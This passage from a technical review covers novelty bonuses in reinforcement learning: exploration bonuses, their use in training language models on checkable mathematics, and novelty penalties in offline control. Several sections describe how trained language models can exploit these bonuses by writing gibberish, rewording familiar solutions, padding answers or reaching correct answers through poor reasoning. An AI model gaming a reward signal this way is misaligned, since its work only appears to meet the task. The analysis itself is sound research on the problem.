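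The value network also generalizes, so it may assign a high value to the door because similar doors led to high bonuses. The agent would then open it because of those other bonuses, and the novelty estimator's error behind this door would still have had no influence on that choice.

Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2026), in *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, say that such agents lack first-visit optimism, a high value for an action the agent has not yet tried. Their method, VBE, computes a bonus b(s,a) for every available action and adds it to the action's estimated value when the agent chooses. They call this a value bonus to distinguish it from a reward the agent receives afterward.

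VBE uses random networks f, each of which assigns a value to every action in every state. A second network learns to predict these values from rewards constructed to produce them:

r = f(s,a) − γf(s′,a′),

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action. If f is 2 now and 5 at the next step, and γ = 0.9, the reward is 2 − 4.5 = −2.5. The value of the current action is then −2.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 2, as intended. The value bonus is the largest gap between any f and its learned copy. Before training the copies are random too, so untried actions generally start with a bonus. Wahab and colleagues prove that a large enough weight on this bonus raises an action's starting value above any chosen level with high probability.

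One test measured coverage in DeepSea, a grid in which the agent moves down one row at each step and chooses only whether to go left or right. The 50-row version has 1,275 reachable positions. With no task reward, every method quickly found about 300 of them. VBE then found the rest within 10,000 episodes, while RND's progress became very slow. The agents estimated each position's value independently, so generalization between positions is unlikely to explain RND's slowdown.

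Choosing actions with some randomness can partly make up for missing optimism. The RND agent in that comparison always took the action with the highest estimated value. Wahab and colleagues also tried RND with PPO, which samples actions from learned probabilities. That agent covered much more of the grid and kept finding new positions, though it didn't reach them all.

VBE's advantage was much less clear on six Atari games, with three runs each. RND did about as well in Breakout, Pong and Qbert and slightly better in Pitfall. In Gravitar, RND was well ahead at first but later fell back to VBE's level. First-visit optimism therefore matters a great deal in a grid built to require it, but its importance in video games is uncertain.

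### Policies as weak adversaries

A policy trained on a novelty bonus is poor at exploiting the estimator's errors, because it learns only from errors it has already encountered, and the scores may have changed by the time it adapts. The best policy in the grid world therefore exploits these errors more than a trained agent will.

*Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that lag limits exploration. An epistemic value function estimates an action's value and how uncertain that value is due to a lack of data. The paper's method, DEVOTE, trains an exploration policy to maximize the sum of an action's estimated task value, its novelty and the novelty it is likely to lead to.

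Neural networks can gradually lose their ability to learn when their objective keeps changing. In a U-shaped maze with no task reward, a growing share of the policy's units became almost inactive, and the agent eventually stopped reaching new areas. Every 50,000 steps, Diaz-Bone and colleagues moved the weights of the policy, and of the network that predicts future novelty, part of the way toward new random values. Stronger resets led to much better coverage. They did not reset the networks that compute the novelty score, so coverage probably improved because the agent responded better to the score.

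DEVOTE also did better than RND in a spiral maze and on a simulated running robot. RND failed in the maze but helped on the robot and in DeepSea. Diaz-Bone and colleagues describe RND as a simple version of their approach because it too learns to predict future novelty. But DEVOTE counts a candidate action's novelty before the agent tries it, while RND scores only the frame that follows the action. DEVOTE and VBE can therefore draw an agent toward an overrated action it has never taken, though trying the action gives the estimator data to correct the error.

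An agent that is poor at finding the estimator's errors can still do damage if an error lies on its usual route and lasts long enough. The PixelCNN agent that kept returning to the torches in Montezuma's Revenge didn't need to find the estimator's worst error, because a moderate one recurred every time it changed rooms.

Agents that train inside a learned model of the world may be better at exploiting errors in the novelty bonus. Such an agent can receive a bonus for a situation it has never encountered, so an error in that bonus can influence its policy before it gets there. SOMBRL, one of the methods Diaz-Bone and colleagues compared with DEVOTE, originally worked this way, training its policy on imagined sequences of events and rewarding it for uncertainty in the model. Diaz-Bone and colleagues used a version that trains on real experience instead, so their results don't test this possibility.

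## Novelty bonuses in training language models

Policies trained on video games are poor at exploiting novelty estimators, partly because they have to encounter an observation whose novelty the estimator overestimates before they can learn to seek it. A language model in training can reach such observations more easily because it writes them itself. Unfamiliar text is easy to write and almost always useless, so designers who use a novelty bonus for text add safeguards, most often a rule that only correct answers can receive the bonus.

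### Training on answers that a program can check

The language model is the policy, and its actions are tokens (words or pieces of words). *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual setup, in which the state is the problem plus all the tokens written so far, and each action appends one more token. The reward typically comes only at the end. In mathematics, a program compares the final answer with the known solution and returns, for example, 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

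A common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), samples a group of answers to each problem. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the correct ones get 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58, and training makes the tokens of the correct answers more likely. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every answer gets 0 and the model learns nothing from that problem. DAPO, a later variant, keeps sampling until a group contains both correct and wrong answers.

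This training can reinforce only the solutions that the model writes. As training favors the ones that work, the model's answers tend to become more alike. Researchers track this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while a high pass@64 means that the model can solve many problems in 64 attempts. Some earlier studies found that training raised accuracy but not pass@k for large k. A novelty bonus is meant to counteract this by rewarding correct solutions more when they take an unusual approach.

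### Why unfamiliar text is an easy target

A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 strings of 100 tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish that the model has never written, and an exact visit count would give each one the full bonus. Exact counts fail on sensible text too. If one answer begins with "First" and another with "Start", they share no later state, even if every other word is the same.

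A language model resembles the generator in a GAN more than a game-playing agent does, because it chooses every token of its output. It still has to find a strange string by sampling, but it always samples at random and can easily produce slightly odd wording.

*Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that appending a token has a completely predictable result. The environment therefore has no equivalent of a television showing static, but the policy can produce noise itself by choosing tokens at random. As with game frames, whether a high score for such text counts as false novelty depends on which strings the designer treats as the same state.

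Gibberish can do harm even if it never earns more than a correct answer. Suppose GRPO samples two wrong answers to a hard problem, and their novelty bonuses are 0.10 and 0.12. Normalization turns these into −1 and +1, so training favors the slightly stranger answer as strongly as it would favor a correct answer over a wrong one.

### Random network distillation on hidden states

*Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, by Punjwani and Goldblum, applies RND to a language model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. For an answer τ, the program averages the hidden states of layer ℓ over all the answer's tokens to get h_ℓ(τ). It does this for three layers, a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the model. Each layer has its own random target f*_ℓ and predictor f_ℓ, and the bonus is

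r_novelty(τ) = average over ℓ of ‖f*_ℓ(h_ℓ(τ)) − f_ℓ(h_ℓ(τ))‖ / √d,

where d = 512 is the number of outputs. If every output is wrong by 0.1, the bonus is 0.1. The predictors take one training step for each update of the policy.

Because the estimator averages hidden states over tokens, its score is probably more sensitive to a change of style throughout an answer than to one new step. Suppose a new idea takes up 100 tokens of a 10,000-token solution and shifts the hidden states there by 1. The average shifts by only 0.01. An odd style that shifts every token's hidden state by 0.1 moves the average ten times as far. In a real model, later hidden states also depend on earlier text, so the new idea may shift the average by more than 0.01. The hidden states also come from the model being trained, so feature drift could make familiar answers look new.

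When Punjwani and Goldblum paid this bonus for every answer, training became unstable, because the model could raise its reward by "generating novel garbage". They report this as an observation, without scores for the unstable runs. Their remedy is a correctness gate:

reward = r_correct + λ · r_novelty · [1 if correct, otherwise 0] + r_overlong.

The first term is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The last term is a penalty between −1 and 0 for answers close to the length limit. A correct answer therefore gets at least 0 and a wrong one at most −1, however large the bonus weight λ is.

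*ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) points out that a gated bonus provides no signal when a group contains no correct answer, although these are the problems where exploration is needed most. Another method, i-MENTOR, does the opposite and gives a bonus based on prediction error only for incorrect answers, according to the survey by Yang and colleagues.

Even with the gate, adding the bonus directly to DAPO made the models slightly worse at mathematics. The table shows pass@1 and pass@64 as percentages, averaged over five problem sets. The results in the last two rows come from using a separate model for exploration.

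| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Ministral-3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 43.4 / 73.8 | 61.1 / 79.9 | 28.0 / 56.5 |
| DAPO | 45.6 / 74.6 | 62.6 / 81.1 | 29.6 / 60.1 |
| DAPO with gated bonus | 45.1 / 74.4 | 62.2 / 80.8 | 29.2 / 59.2 |
| Explorer and student, one round | 48.9 / 77.8 | 64.7 / 84.5 | 32.2 / 64.6 |
| Explorers and students, several rounds | 51.8 / 83.0 | 66.5 / 87.6 | 34.8 / 72.6 |

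The direct bonus made answers more varied. On the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, the share of distinct four-token sequences in Qwen3-1.7B's answers rose from 0.308 to 0.342, and the average number of different final answers per problem rose from 8.5 to 9.4. Each problem has only one correct answer, so the additional answers were wrong, even though the gate blocked the bonus for wrong answers. The model seems to have generalized from the rewards for unusual correct answers and become more variable overall.

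The direct bonus also reduced abilities that the training did not test. Punjwani and Goldblum found that the model trained with the bonus scored below the base model on general knowledge, logic puzzles and instruction following. They call the drops modest but expect larger ones in longer training runs. Because the reward covers only mathematics, a model could, as they put it, forget most of Wikipedia and still earn a high reward.

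### Separate models for exploring and learning

Punjwani and Goldblum's solution, Exploration-Distillation, gives the bonus to a model that nobody will use afterward. This explorer starts as a copy of the base model and trains for 200 steps with the gated bonus. The program then collects the explorer's answers and keeps those that are correct, end within a token limit and contain no repetition loops. From these it takes the shortest answer to each problem, up to 500 in all.

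A second copy of the base model, the student, learns to imitate the selected answers and then trains for 100 steps with DAPO and no novelty bonus. The student therefore never receives a reward for exploiting errors in the novelty estimator, and those errors can affect it only through the short, correct solutions it imitates. In the multi-round version, the next explorers start from the student, and λ falls from 0.75 to 0.25.

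The filters and the final training both matter. On the AIME 2024 problems, Qwen3-1.7B scored 50.1% with DAPO alone and 52.8% with the full procedure. Training the student on unfiltered answers lowered the score to 49.8%, as did skipping the final training.

Training the explorer separately from the student allows much stronger exploration. With λ = 2, an explorer gave 23.6 different final answers per AIME problem, compared with 8.5 for DAPO. Its student gave 7.9, so the filtering removed the extra variety along with the errors. With λ = 0.5, the explorer gave 12.6 and the student 9.9. A model trained directly with the bonus gave only 9.4. It isn't clear why the λ = 0.5 explorer was more varied than this model, since both had the same reward and differed mainly in the number of training steps, 200 and 300 respectively.

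Replacing RND with another novelty bonus made little difference. In the single-round version, average accuracy was 48.9% with RND, 47.4% with a bonus for distance from the nearest earlier answers, and 48.1% with a bonus based on how well past answers covered each direction in feature space. All three did better than DAPO. The accuracy of the novelty score therefore seems to matter less than the rest of the procedure. An explorer with no bonus would be a useful control, but the reported bonus weights for explorers run from 0.25 to 2.

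A designer can also avoid training on the novelty score. *Large Language Models Explore by Latent Distilling* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a trained novelty estimator only to guide the sampling of answers, so no policy learns to exploit its errors.

### The model's own surprise, with a cap

Some bonuses use the probabilities that the language model already computes instead of a trained estimator. *CDE* (Dai, Song et al., 2025) rewards answers that are improbable under the current policy. Its bonus B is the average of −log π over the answer's tokens, where π is the probability the policy gave each token. B is the logarithm of perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. If the policy gives every token a probability of 0.5, B is 0.69. If it gives every token a probability of 0.1, B is 2.30.

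Unlike RND or a count, this score does not depend on a separate record of what the model has written, so repeating an answer lowers its bonus only if training makes the answer more probable. The policy can also raise the bonus by becoming more random. For answers of a fixed length, the average bonus equals the entropy of the policy's token choices, which is greatest when all tokens are equally likely. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, this maximum is ln 100,000, or about 11.5. A policy that chooses tokens this way writes gibberish, and its bonus does not shrink over time.

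A trained estimator such as RND may handle random strings better. Long random strings probably have similar average hidden states, so a predictor trained on many of them could have low error on new ones too. The language model would then have to find new kinds of gibberish to keep earning a bonus.

Dai and colleagues warn that an unlimited bonus could reward improbable answers of low quality. They therefore cap it relative to the task reward r:

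total reward = r + ω · min(|r|/κ, αB).

Here ω is the weight of the bonus, which usually falls during training, and α sets its scale. With ω = 1, κ = 3 and a reward of −1 for wrong answers, a confident wrong answer gets close to −1, while a surprising one gets at most −0.67. No wrong answer can end up with a positive reward. If wrong answers get a reward of 0, the cap is also 0, so they receive no bonus.

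With GRPO, the bonus raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on four sets of mathematics problems from 48.2% to 50.6%. This gain depended on the schedule of ω. When Dai and colleagues kept ω constant, the average stayed at 48.2% and the policy's entropy kept fluctuating, so the cap alone was not enough to improve the score. The best schedule kept the bonus strong at first and then removed it abruptly.

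One reason may be that a cap on the reward doesn't limit the bonus's influence on training. When the answers in a group are all correct or all wrong, GRPO's normalization magnifies small differences between their capped bonuses. Hu and colleagues avoid this by adding their bonus after the normalization, so small differences in novelty stay small.

Dai and colleagues also tested a trained measure of uncertainty. They gave the network that predicts rewards several output heads, trained each on a different sample of the data, and used the disagreement between heads as the bonus. In these experiments, which used PPO instead of GRPO, the bonus with 16 heads raised the average score from 46.5% to 48.6%. The disagreement fell steadily during training and was larger on unfamiliar problems, as a novelty score should be. They also tried counting hash codes, but this failed before training began. Most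 answers fell into the same few codes or neighboring ones, so the counts could hardly distinguish them.

### A standard of novelty that does not move

If a novelty bonus is based on the current policy, the same answer can score differently after each update, because the policy's probabilities change. Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, instead use a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. They score each answer by the average surprise of its 100 most surprising tokens under this reference model. An average over all tokens would barely distinguish one answer from another, because the answers are about 25,000 tokens long and most tokens are predictable in any solution.

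Only correct answers receive the bonus. The program measures, in standard deviations, how far each score is from those of the other correct answers to the same problem, then limits the result to between −2 and 2 and multiplies it by 0.1. The bonus can therefore change the reward by at most 0.2, a fifth of the maximum for a correct answer.

A frozen standard cannot learn that an odd phrase has become routine. Comparing answers within each problem partly makes up for this, because once every correct answer contains the phrase, it no longer distinguishes them and earns no bonus. Hu and colleagues use a different fixed standard, a small pretrained model that converts each answer into a list of numbers. The bonus is 1 minus the answer's highest cosine similarity to other answers in the same group and to recent correct ones. The memory of recent correct answers holds only six per problem, so an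 old solution can count as new again once it drops out.

The table summarizes how the scores respond when a model repeats an answer.

| Novelty score | Separately trained estimator | Effect of repeating an answer |
|---|---|---|
| RND on hidden states | Yes | Falls as the predictor learns |
| Coin-flip counts | Yes | Falls as the count grows |
| Surprise to the current policy | No | Falls if the policy makes the answer more probable |
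| Surprise to a frozen model | No | Unchanged, but falls relative to others if they become similar |
| Distance from earlier answers | No | Stays low while a similar answer is in memory |

Maniparambil and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles and tested it on hard math problems. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it solved 29 of 100 problems within 32 attempts. With the novelty bonus, it solved 36. Pass@1 barely changed, from 2.8% to 3.2%. The model trained with the bonus solved 16 problems that the other missed, but missed 9 that the other solved. If a coin toss had decided each of these 25 problems, a split at least this uneven would occur about 23% of the time, so the advantage could be due to chance.

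The bonus also lowered accuracy on some of the training puzzles, from 79.5% to 46.0% on Bridges and from 57.0% to 47.0% on Undead. Accuracy rose from 53.5% to 66.7% on Pattern, and slightly on Galaxies.

### Correct answers in odd wording

A correctness gate checks only the final answer, so a model can still earn the bonus by writing a familiar solution in strange words or adding irrelevant text before the answer. On the puzzles used by Maniparambil and colleagues, the novelty scores of correct answers to the same problem had a typical standard deviation of 0.28. If ten of the 100 most surprising tokens in an answer each became 150 times less likely under the reference model, its score would rise by 0.5. Ten odd words in a 25,000-token solution could therefore earn most of the maximum bonus.

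Their analysis gives some evidence that the model did more than this. They trained a classifier to label the steps in each solution. Ordinary reinforcement learning had reduced the number of tentative hypotheses per solution from 2.0 to 0.6, and of abandoned approaches from 0.41 to 0.08. With the bonus, these figures were 1.2 and 0.41. These changes explain only part of the result, because on the 16 problems that only the model with the bonus solved, just 3 of its 24 correct solutions contained the pattern of hypothesis and retreat they were looking for.

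Hu and colleagues compared two scores, one that a model can raise by rewording and one that is harder to raise that way. All versions also used their method of restarting from promising partial solutions. The figures are averages over six sets of mathematics problems.

| Bonus for correct answers | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0 | 65.2 |
| Surprise to the current policy | 49.4 | 67.9 |
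| New four-token sequences | 51.0 | 68.2 |
| Distance between whole answers | 52.0 | 73.2 |

The four-token score was 1 point behind on pass@1 but 5 points behind on pass@16. Hu and colleagues suggest that it rewards paraphrases of the same solution, which add variety without solving more problems. The results fit this explanation but support it only indirectly, because the study did not measure how much of the bonus went to paraphrases.

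Raising the weight of the whole-answer distance from 1 to 5 reduced pass@1 to 41.6% and pass@16 to 60.9%, both lower than with no bonus. The gate was in place throughout, so rewarding novelty among correct answers was enough to cause these drops.

Punjwani and Goldblum also measured whether a solution's reasoning supports its final answer, which the gate doesn't check. The novelty bonus typically reduced this support in their explorers, although the effect was mild by the last round. A gated bonus can therefore reward a correct answer reached through poor reasoning. Their filter for the shortest solution gives some protection against padding, but it doesn't check the reasoning either.

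A direct test would reword correct solutions without changing the mathematics and compare their novelty scores before and after. If rewording raised the scores as much as switching to a different method did, the bonus would largely reward style. None of these studies seems to report such a test.

### Coin-flip counts and padding

Padding is a particular risk when the program gives a bonus for every token. Zhang and colleagues' method, MERCI, attaches a coin-flip network to a second copy of the language model to estimate a count, N, for each state along an answer. For each token, the network estimates 1/N, which they treat as the uncertainty, or variance, at that point.

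MERCI weakens the incentive to pad answers but does not remove it. It adds up the variances of an answer's tokens and takes the square root of the total. The more common approach takes the square root at each token and then adds, which gives long answers too large a bonus. If every token has a variance of 1, an answer of 10,000 tokens gets a bonus of 100 under MERCI and 10,000 under the common approach. Adding 1,000 tokens of padding raises the MERCI bonus by about 5% and the other by 10%.

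Zhang and colleagues add three filters. They keep only the tokens with the highest bonuses in each answer, for instance the top half, and then only those in runs of several neighboring tokens. They also exclude material they know is irrelevant, such as Python code in a mathematics task where the model cannot run it. This last filter works only for distractions that the designer has anticipated. Zhang and colleagues report that MERCI outperforms strong baselines in mathematics and in writing database queries.

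In earlier work, *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used coin-flip counts on tasks where no program can check the answers. They trained models on preferences between answers, with a small scoring model choosing the better ones. They computed the counts from the hidden states of a fixed language model, so the features could not drift within a round. On a standard test of instruction following, the bonus raised Zephyr-7B's best length-corrected win rate from 22.2% to 27.2%.

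In the last of three rounds, Zephyr's corrected win rate fell from 27.2% to 26.9%, while its uncorrected rate rose from 22.6% to 23.6%. The average length of its answers had grown from 1,655 characters to 1,739. Bai and colleagues suspect that the bonus encouraged longer answers because length made them look new. However, the model trained without the bonus ended at 1,717 characters, only 22 fewer. Another model, Llama-3-8B, ended at an average of 1,930 characters both with and without the bonus.

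## Novelty as a penalty in offline control and answer selection

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded experience. This is useful where trial and error would be dangerous or expensive, as in healthcare or driving. The recordings don't show what unfamiliar actions would lead to, so some designers subtract a novelty score from the reward instead of adding one. Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues (2021) call this "anti-exploration" in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration*. The policy is then trained to favor actions with low novelty scores, so it can exploit the estimator's errors when unfamiliar actions are scored as familiar.

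### Why unfamiliar actions look good

These methods train a value network, Q(s,a), to estimate the return from taking action a in state s. For a recorded step from s to s′ with reward r, the network learns to output r + γQ(s′,a′), where a′ is the action the policy would take next. The recordings contain s′ but may contain nothing like a′, in which case Q(s′,a′) is a guess.

Suppose a familiar action is worth 10 and the network estimates its value correctly. An unfamiliar action is worth 2, but the network estimates 15. The policy chooses the unfamiliar action, and with γ = 0.99 the step leading to this state gets a value of 14.9 instead of 9.9. The error then spreads to earlier steps. An agent learning online would correct its estimate after trying the action and getting 2, but an offline agent cannot try it.

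The obvious remedy is to subtract the novelty score b from the reward r. Rezaeifar and colleagues point out that this would do almost nothing, because r always belongs to a recorded action, whose score is close to zero. They subtract the score from the value of the next action instead, so that the network learns

r + γ[Q(s′,a′) − b(s′,a′)].

If the unfamiliar action gets a novelty score of 8, its penalized value is 7 and the policy prefers the familiar action at 10. If the estimator gives it a score of only 1, the penalized value is 14 and the policy still makes the mistake of choosing it. False novelty also does harm, because a score of 4 on the familiar action would lower its value to 6, and the policy would switch to the unfamiliar action even if that action had correctly scored 8.

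### Better access to the estimator

Two obstacles to exploiting a novelty bonus are absent in offline control. The score does not change, because the program trains the novelty estimator on the recordings and then freezes it. The agent also does not need to reach an observation first, because the program can score any action in a recorded state without anyone taking that action.

The policy's third advantage is that its output is usually a list of continuous numbers, such as the forces to apply at a robot's joints. Training can therefore backpropagate through the value network and the novelty estimator to find which small change to the action would raise Q − b. A GAN's generator learns from its discriminator in the same way. However, the offline policy controls only the action, because the states come from the recordings.

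In theory, this makes missed novelty a serious danger. The selection effect favored frames with overestimated novelty when novelty was a bonus, but now it favors actions that the value network overrates and whose novelty the estimator underestimates.

### Whether RND can tell familiar actions from unfamiliar ones

Rezaeifar and colleagues first tested whether RND can distinguish recorded actions from other actions. They used the walker2d-medium dataset, in which a moderately good policy controls a simulated two-legged robot. They trained RND on the recorded state-action pairs, then kept the states and replaced the actions with random actions, actions from other states, or the recorded actions with noise added. RND scored all of these about the same as the originals.

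They suggest that RND suits images, where random networks are known to pick up meaningful features, but does not carry over easily to continuous actions. They instead trained an autoencoder to compress each action and reconstruct it using the state. The penalty is the squared distance between the action and its reconstruction. This score separated recorded actions from most of the changed ones and rose as they added more noise. Their agent trained with this penalty was competitive with the best earlier methods.

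Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) repeated the RND test on the same dataset in *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* and got the opposite result. Using a target and predictor with four layers each, RND separated the recorded actions from random and noisy ones about as well as disagreement among 25 trained value networks did.

They found one difference between their code and the code published by Rezaeifar and colleagues, whose predictor had two fewer layers than the target. They do not claim this is the cause, because the earlier paper does not list the settings used for its final results.

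The explanation is plausible because a predictor too small to represent the target keeps a high error even on its training data, as in the two-room game. Recorded actions would then get high novelty scores, as would all other actions. Training predictors of both sizes on the same recordings and comparing their scores would test this explanation, but Nikulin and colleagues do not report doing this.

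Even the favorable result doesn't rule out exploitation, because it concerns randomly altered actions, while policy training searches for the lowest score. Suppose recorded actions score 1, and the scores of unfamiliar actions are normally distributed with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. The two groups barely overlap, yet the lowest of a million independent unfamiliar scores would be about 0.14, which is below the score of the recorded actions.

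### A policy that could not find the low scores

Good separation did not lead to good performance. Nikulin and colleagues added the plain RND penalty to SAC (soft actor-critic), a standard algorithm for continuous actions, and the resulting agent scored below CQL, an established offline method that uses no novelty estimator. They suspected that the policy could not reduce the penalty.

To test this, they removed the value network and the task reward. They trained the policy only to minimize the RND score, apart from SAC's usual small reward for randomness. Recorded actions have the lowest scores by design, so a successful policy would imitate them. They ran the test three times on each of three simulated robots, halfcheetah, hopper and walker2d.

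With the usual target, which receives the state and the action joined into one list, the policy's penalty stayed far above the level of the recorded actions. Its actions did not approach the recorded ones and in some cases moved further away. Several other designs of the target failed too. The one that worked was FiLM (feature-wise linear modulation), in which the action passes through the network and the state rescales and shifts the hidden units:

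new value = scale(s) × old value + shift(s).

Suppose an action gives two hidden units the values 2 and −1. In a state with scales of 0.5 and 3 and shifts of 1 and 0, they become 2 and −3. In another state, with scales of 2 and 0 and shifts of 0 and 1, they become 4 and 1. The same action can therefore pass different values to the rest of the network depending on the state. With this target, the policy lowered the penalty to about the level of the recorded actions and learned to imitate those actions.

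Nikulin and colleagues illustrated a possible reason with a small artificial dataset. It has four states, and in each the recorded actions fill a different corner of a square. The researchers drew arrows showing the direction in which the penalty falls fastest. With the joined list, the arrows were erratic and pointed to the correct corner only from nearby, whereas with FiLM they pointed there smoothly from everywhere in the square. The researchers suspect that something similar happens with real robot data but say this example cannot establish it.

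The same idea might explain the success of the autoencoder penalty, which is the squared distance between an action and its reconstruction. If the reconstruction changes little as the action changes, the penalty falls fastest when the action moves straight toward the reconstruction, which gives the policy a clear direction to follow.

A policy exploiting missed novelty would receive a low penalty while choosing actions far from the recorded ones. Nikulin and colleagues measured the penalty and the distance from recorded actions and found no such case. Both were high with the joined list and low with FiLM. However, their test had no value network, which removed the main incentive to exploit the estimator. Without one, an unfamiliar action with a low penalty is no better for the policy than a recorded action with the same penalty. In a full agent, the value network may greatly overrate the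 unfamiliar action, and training would pull the policy toward it.

### Predictors that generalize too well

For their final method, SAC-RND, Nikulin and colleagues combined the FiLM target with a predictor that multiplies state and action features in its first layer. They chose this predictor because it averaged 99.9 on six datasets, compared with 89.6 for one that uses the joined list.

They also chose not to make the predictor larger than the target, although the original RND work had done so. With robot states instead of images, they observed that a larger predictor could sometimes match the target on unfamiliar actions, so those actions may score too low. A predictor that is too small instead scores recorded actions too high. Both errors narrow the gap between recorded and unfamiliar actions, but the policy can exploit only the low scores on unfamiliar actions.

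Jeong and colleagues see overgeneralization as RND's underlying problem in both exploration and offline learning. In their view, the penalty fails because the predictor matches the target even on actions outside the data. They acknowledge that FiLM gives good results but say that earlier work had not identified the underlying cause. They describe FiLM as a change to the predictor, whereas Nikulin and colleagues apply it to the target. This difference matters for Jeong and colleagues' theory, in which missed novelty depends on how much the target varies in ways that are hard for the predictor to learn. Applying FiLM to the target might add such variation.

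If overgeneralization were the main problem, the policy should reach low penalties with actions unlike any in the recordings, whereas if erratic gradients were, the penalty should stay high. Nikulin and colleagues found that it stayed high, so for the plain version of RND the evidence favors their explanation, erratic gradients. Jeong and colleagues demonstrated overgeneralization on two-dimensional datasets such as the ring, but do not report repeating the test without a value network.

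Both faults could still be real. A smooth penalty makes it easier for the policy to reach familiar actions, but it would also make it easier to reach any unfamiliar action with a low novelty score. Fixing the gradients could therefore make missed novelty more dangerous.

The bandwidths that Jeong and colleagues chose for their own method, RFF-RND, are a further hint that smoothness matters for offline policies. The bandwidth controls how quickly the target varies. A narrow bandwidth should be better at exposing actions just outside the data, while a wide one gives a smoother penalty. They tried bandwidths of 1, 2 and 3 on the 18 locomotion datasets and selected 3, the widest, for ten of them. This is weak evidence because they tuned the weight of the penalty at the same time.

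### Scores on the D4RL benchmark

Researchers usually compare offline methods on D4RL, a collection of recordings from simulated tasks. D4RL scales its scores so that a random policy gets about 0 and an expert about 100. The locomotion average covers six datasets each for halfcheetah, hopper and walker2d. In the six AntMaze datasets, a four-legged robot must reach a goal in a maze. The table gives the averages that Jeong and colleagues report.

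| Penalty added to SAC | Locomotion | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2 | 0.0 |
| RND | 82.5 | 61.0 |
| DRND | 85.9 | 76.0 |
| RFF-RND | 87.8 | 76.6 |

The scores without a penalty illustrate overestimation. On halfcheetah, SAC alone scored −0.8 when trained on recordings of an expert, who seldom does anything unusual. It scored 86.8 when trained on recordings of an entire training run, which mix good and bad actions. Adding any of the three penalties lowered that score, to between 81.2 and 84.3. The value network has to extrapolate less when the recordings are varied, so a penalty prevents less overestimation and may hold the policy back.

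The penalty probably did not cause the whole rise from 16.2 to 82.5. Nikulin and colleagues also normalized the layers of the value network, which they say greatly improves stability. In addition, the scores for SAC alone come from a separate study.

The differences between the penalties are harder to interpret because Jeong and colleagues took the RND and DRND scores from earlier papers. Yang and colleagues, who designed DRND, had also taken the RND scores from someone else's experiments. Nikulin and colleagues ran RND themselves, with four runs per dataset instead of ten, and got averages of 85.2 on locomotion and 76.6 on AntMaze. RFF-RND's average is 2.6 points higher than theirs on locomotion and the same on AntMaze.

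Such comparisons are unstable even on individual datasets. On hopper-random, RND scored 31.3 in the original experiments and 19.6 in the later ones. On four of the six AntMaze datasets, the later RND scores had standard deviations of 25 points or more across runs. The largest standard deviation for DRND and RFF-RND was about 10. The evidence that these two methods are more consistent is stronger than the evidence for any small lead in their average scores.

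The two methods being compared differ in their penalties as well as their targets. Jeong and colleagues use the logarithm of 1 plus the novelty score, while Nikulin and colleagues use the score itself, divided by a measure of its typical size.

ReBRAC does nearly as well with a simpler penalty. It penalizes a policy for moving away from the recorded action, which requires no novelty estimator, and it averaged 81.4 on locomotion and 76.9 on AntMaze. A novelty score should in principle be more flexible, since it can permit any familiar action, not just the one recorded at that moment, but the benefit looks modest on these tasks.

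The AntMaze result for RFF-RND is especially hard to explain in terms of novelty. For three of the six datasets, Jeong and colleagues chose a bandwidth of 0.001. By their formula, the target's values on two inputs 0.01 apart then have a correlation of e^−50, which is practically zero. What the predictor learned about one action would hardly carry over to a very similar one, so it isn't clear how the score could separate familiar actions from unfamiliar ones.

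### Why good scores can hide exploitation

All of these methods depend on the weight of the penalty. Nikulin and colleagues chose it separately for each dataset, with values from 0.1 to 25 on locomotion. They estimate that a designer would need to try at least five trained policies in the simulator to get satisfactory results. In a real offline problem, the designer may not be able to run such trials.

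Jeong and colleagues suggest setting the bandwidth as a fraction of the median distance between inputs, which shortens one part of this search. A bandwidth of half that distance did about as well as the tuned bandwidth on 10 of 17 locomotion datasets, and the best of three fixed fractions did so on all 17. The designer still has to choose among the fractions and set the weight.

This tuning can conceal exploitation. If a penalty weight lets the policy find overrated actions with low penalties, the robot falls over and scores badly, and researchers leave that weight out of the comparison. The published averages come from the settings where such failures did the least damage. They are good evidence that a careful designer can make the penalty work, but they don't reliably show how often a policy exploits its errors.

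A low score is also ambiguous. The policy may have exploited novel actions that the estimator missed, failed to find the familiar actions, or copied mediocre recordings because the penalty was too strong. To tell these apart, a researcher would have to take measurements during full training, with the value network in place. These could include the penalty on the policy's actions, the distance of those actions from recorded actions in similar states, and the return they produce in the simulator. Exploitation would appear as a low penalty, a large distance and a return far below the value network's estimate. None of these studies seems to report all three measurements.

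### Choosing the best of many answers

The same penalty can help choose among answers from a language model. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N answers to a question, a reward model scores them, and the program returns the one with the highest score. The reward model is a network trained to estimate the quality of answers, and it makes mistakes. As N grows, the top answer is more likely to have ranked first because of such a mistake.

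Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, subtract a prediction error from the reward:

score = reward − λ × ‖predictor − target‖².

The target here is the hidden state that the reward model computes for the answer at one of its layers, rather than the output of a random network. The predictor learns to reproduce this hidden state on answers that the language model wrote to training questions, and nobody has to mark those answers as right or wrong. Training then stops, so the penalty for a given answer stays fixed.

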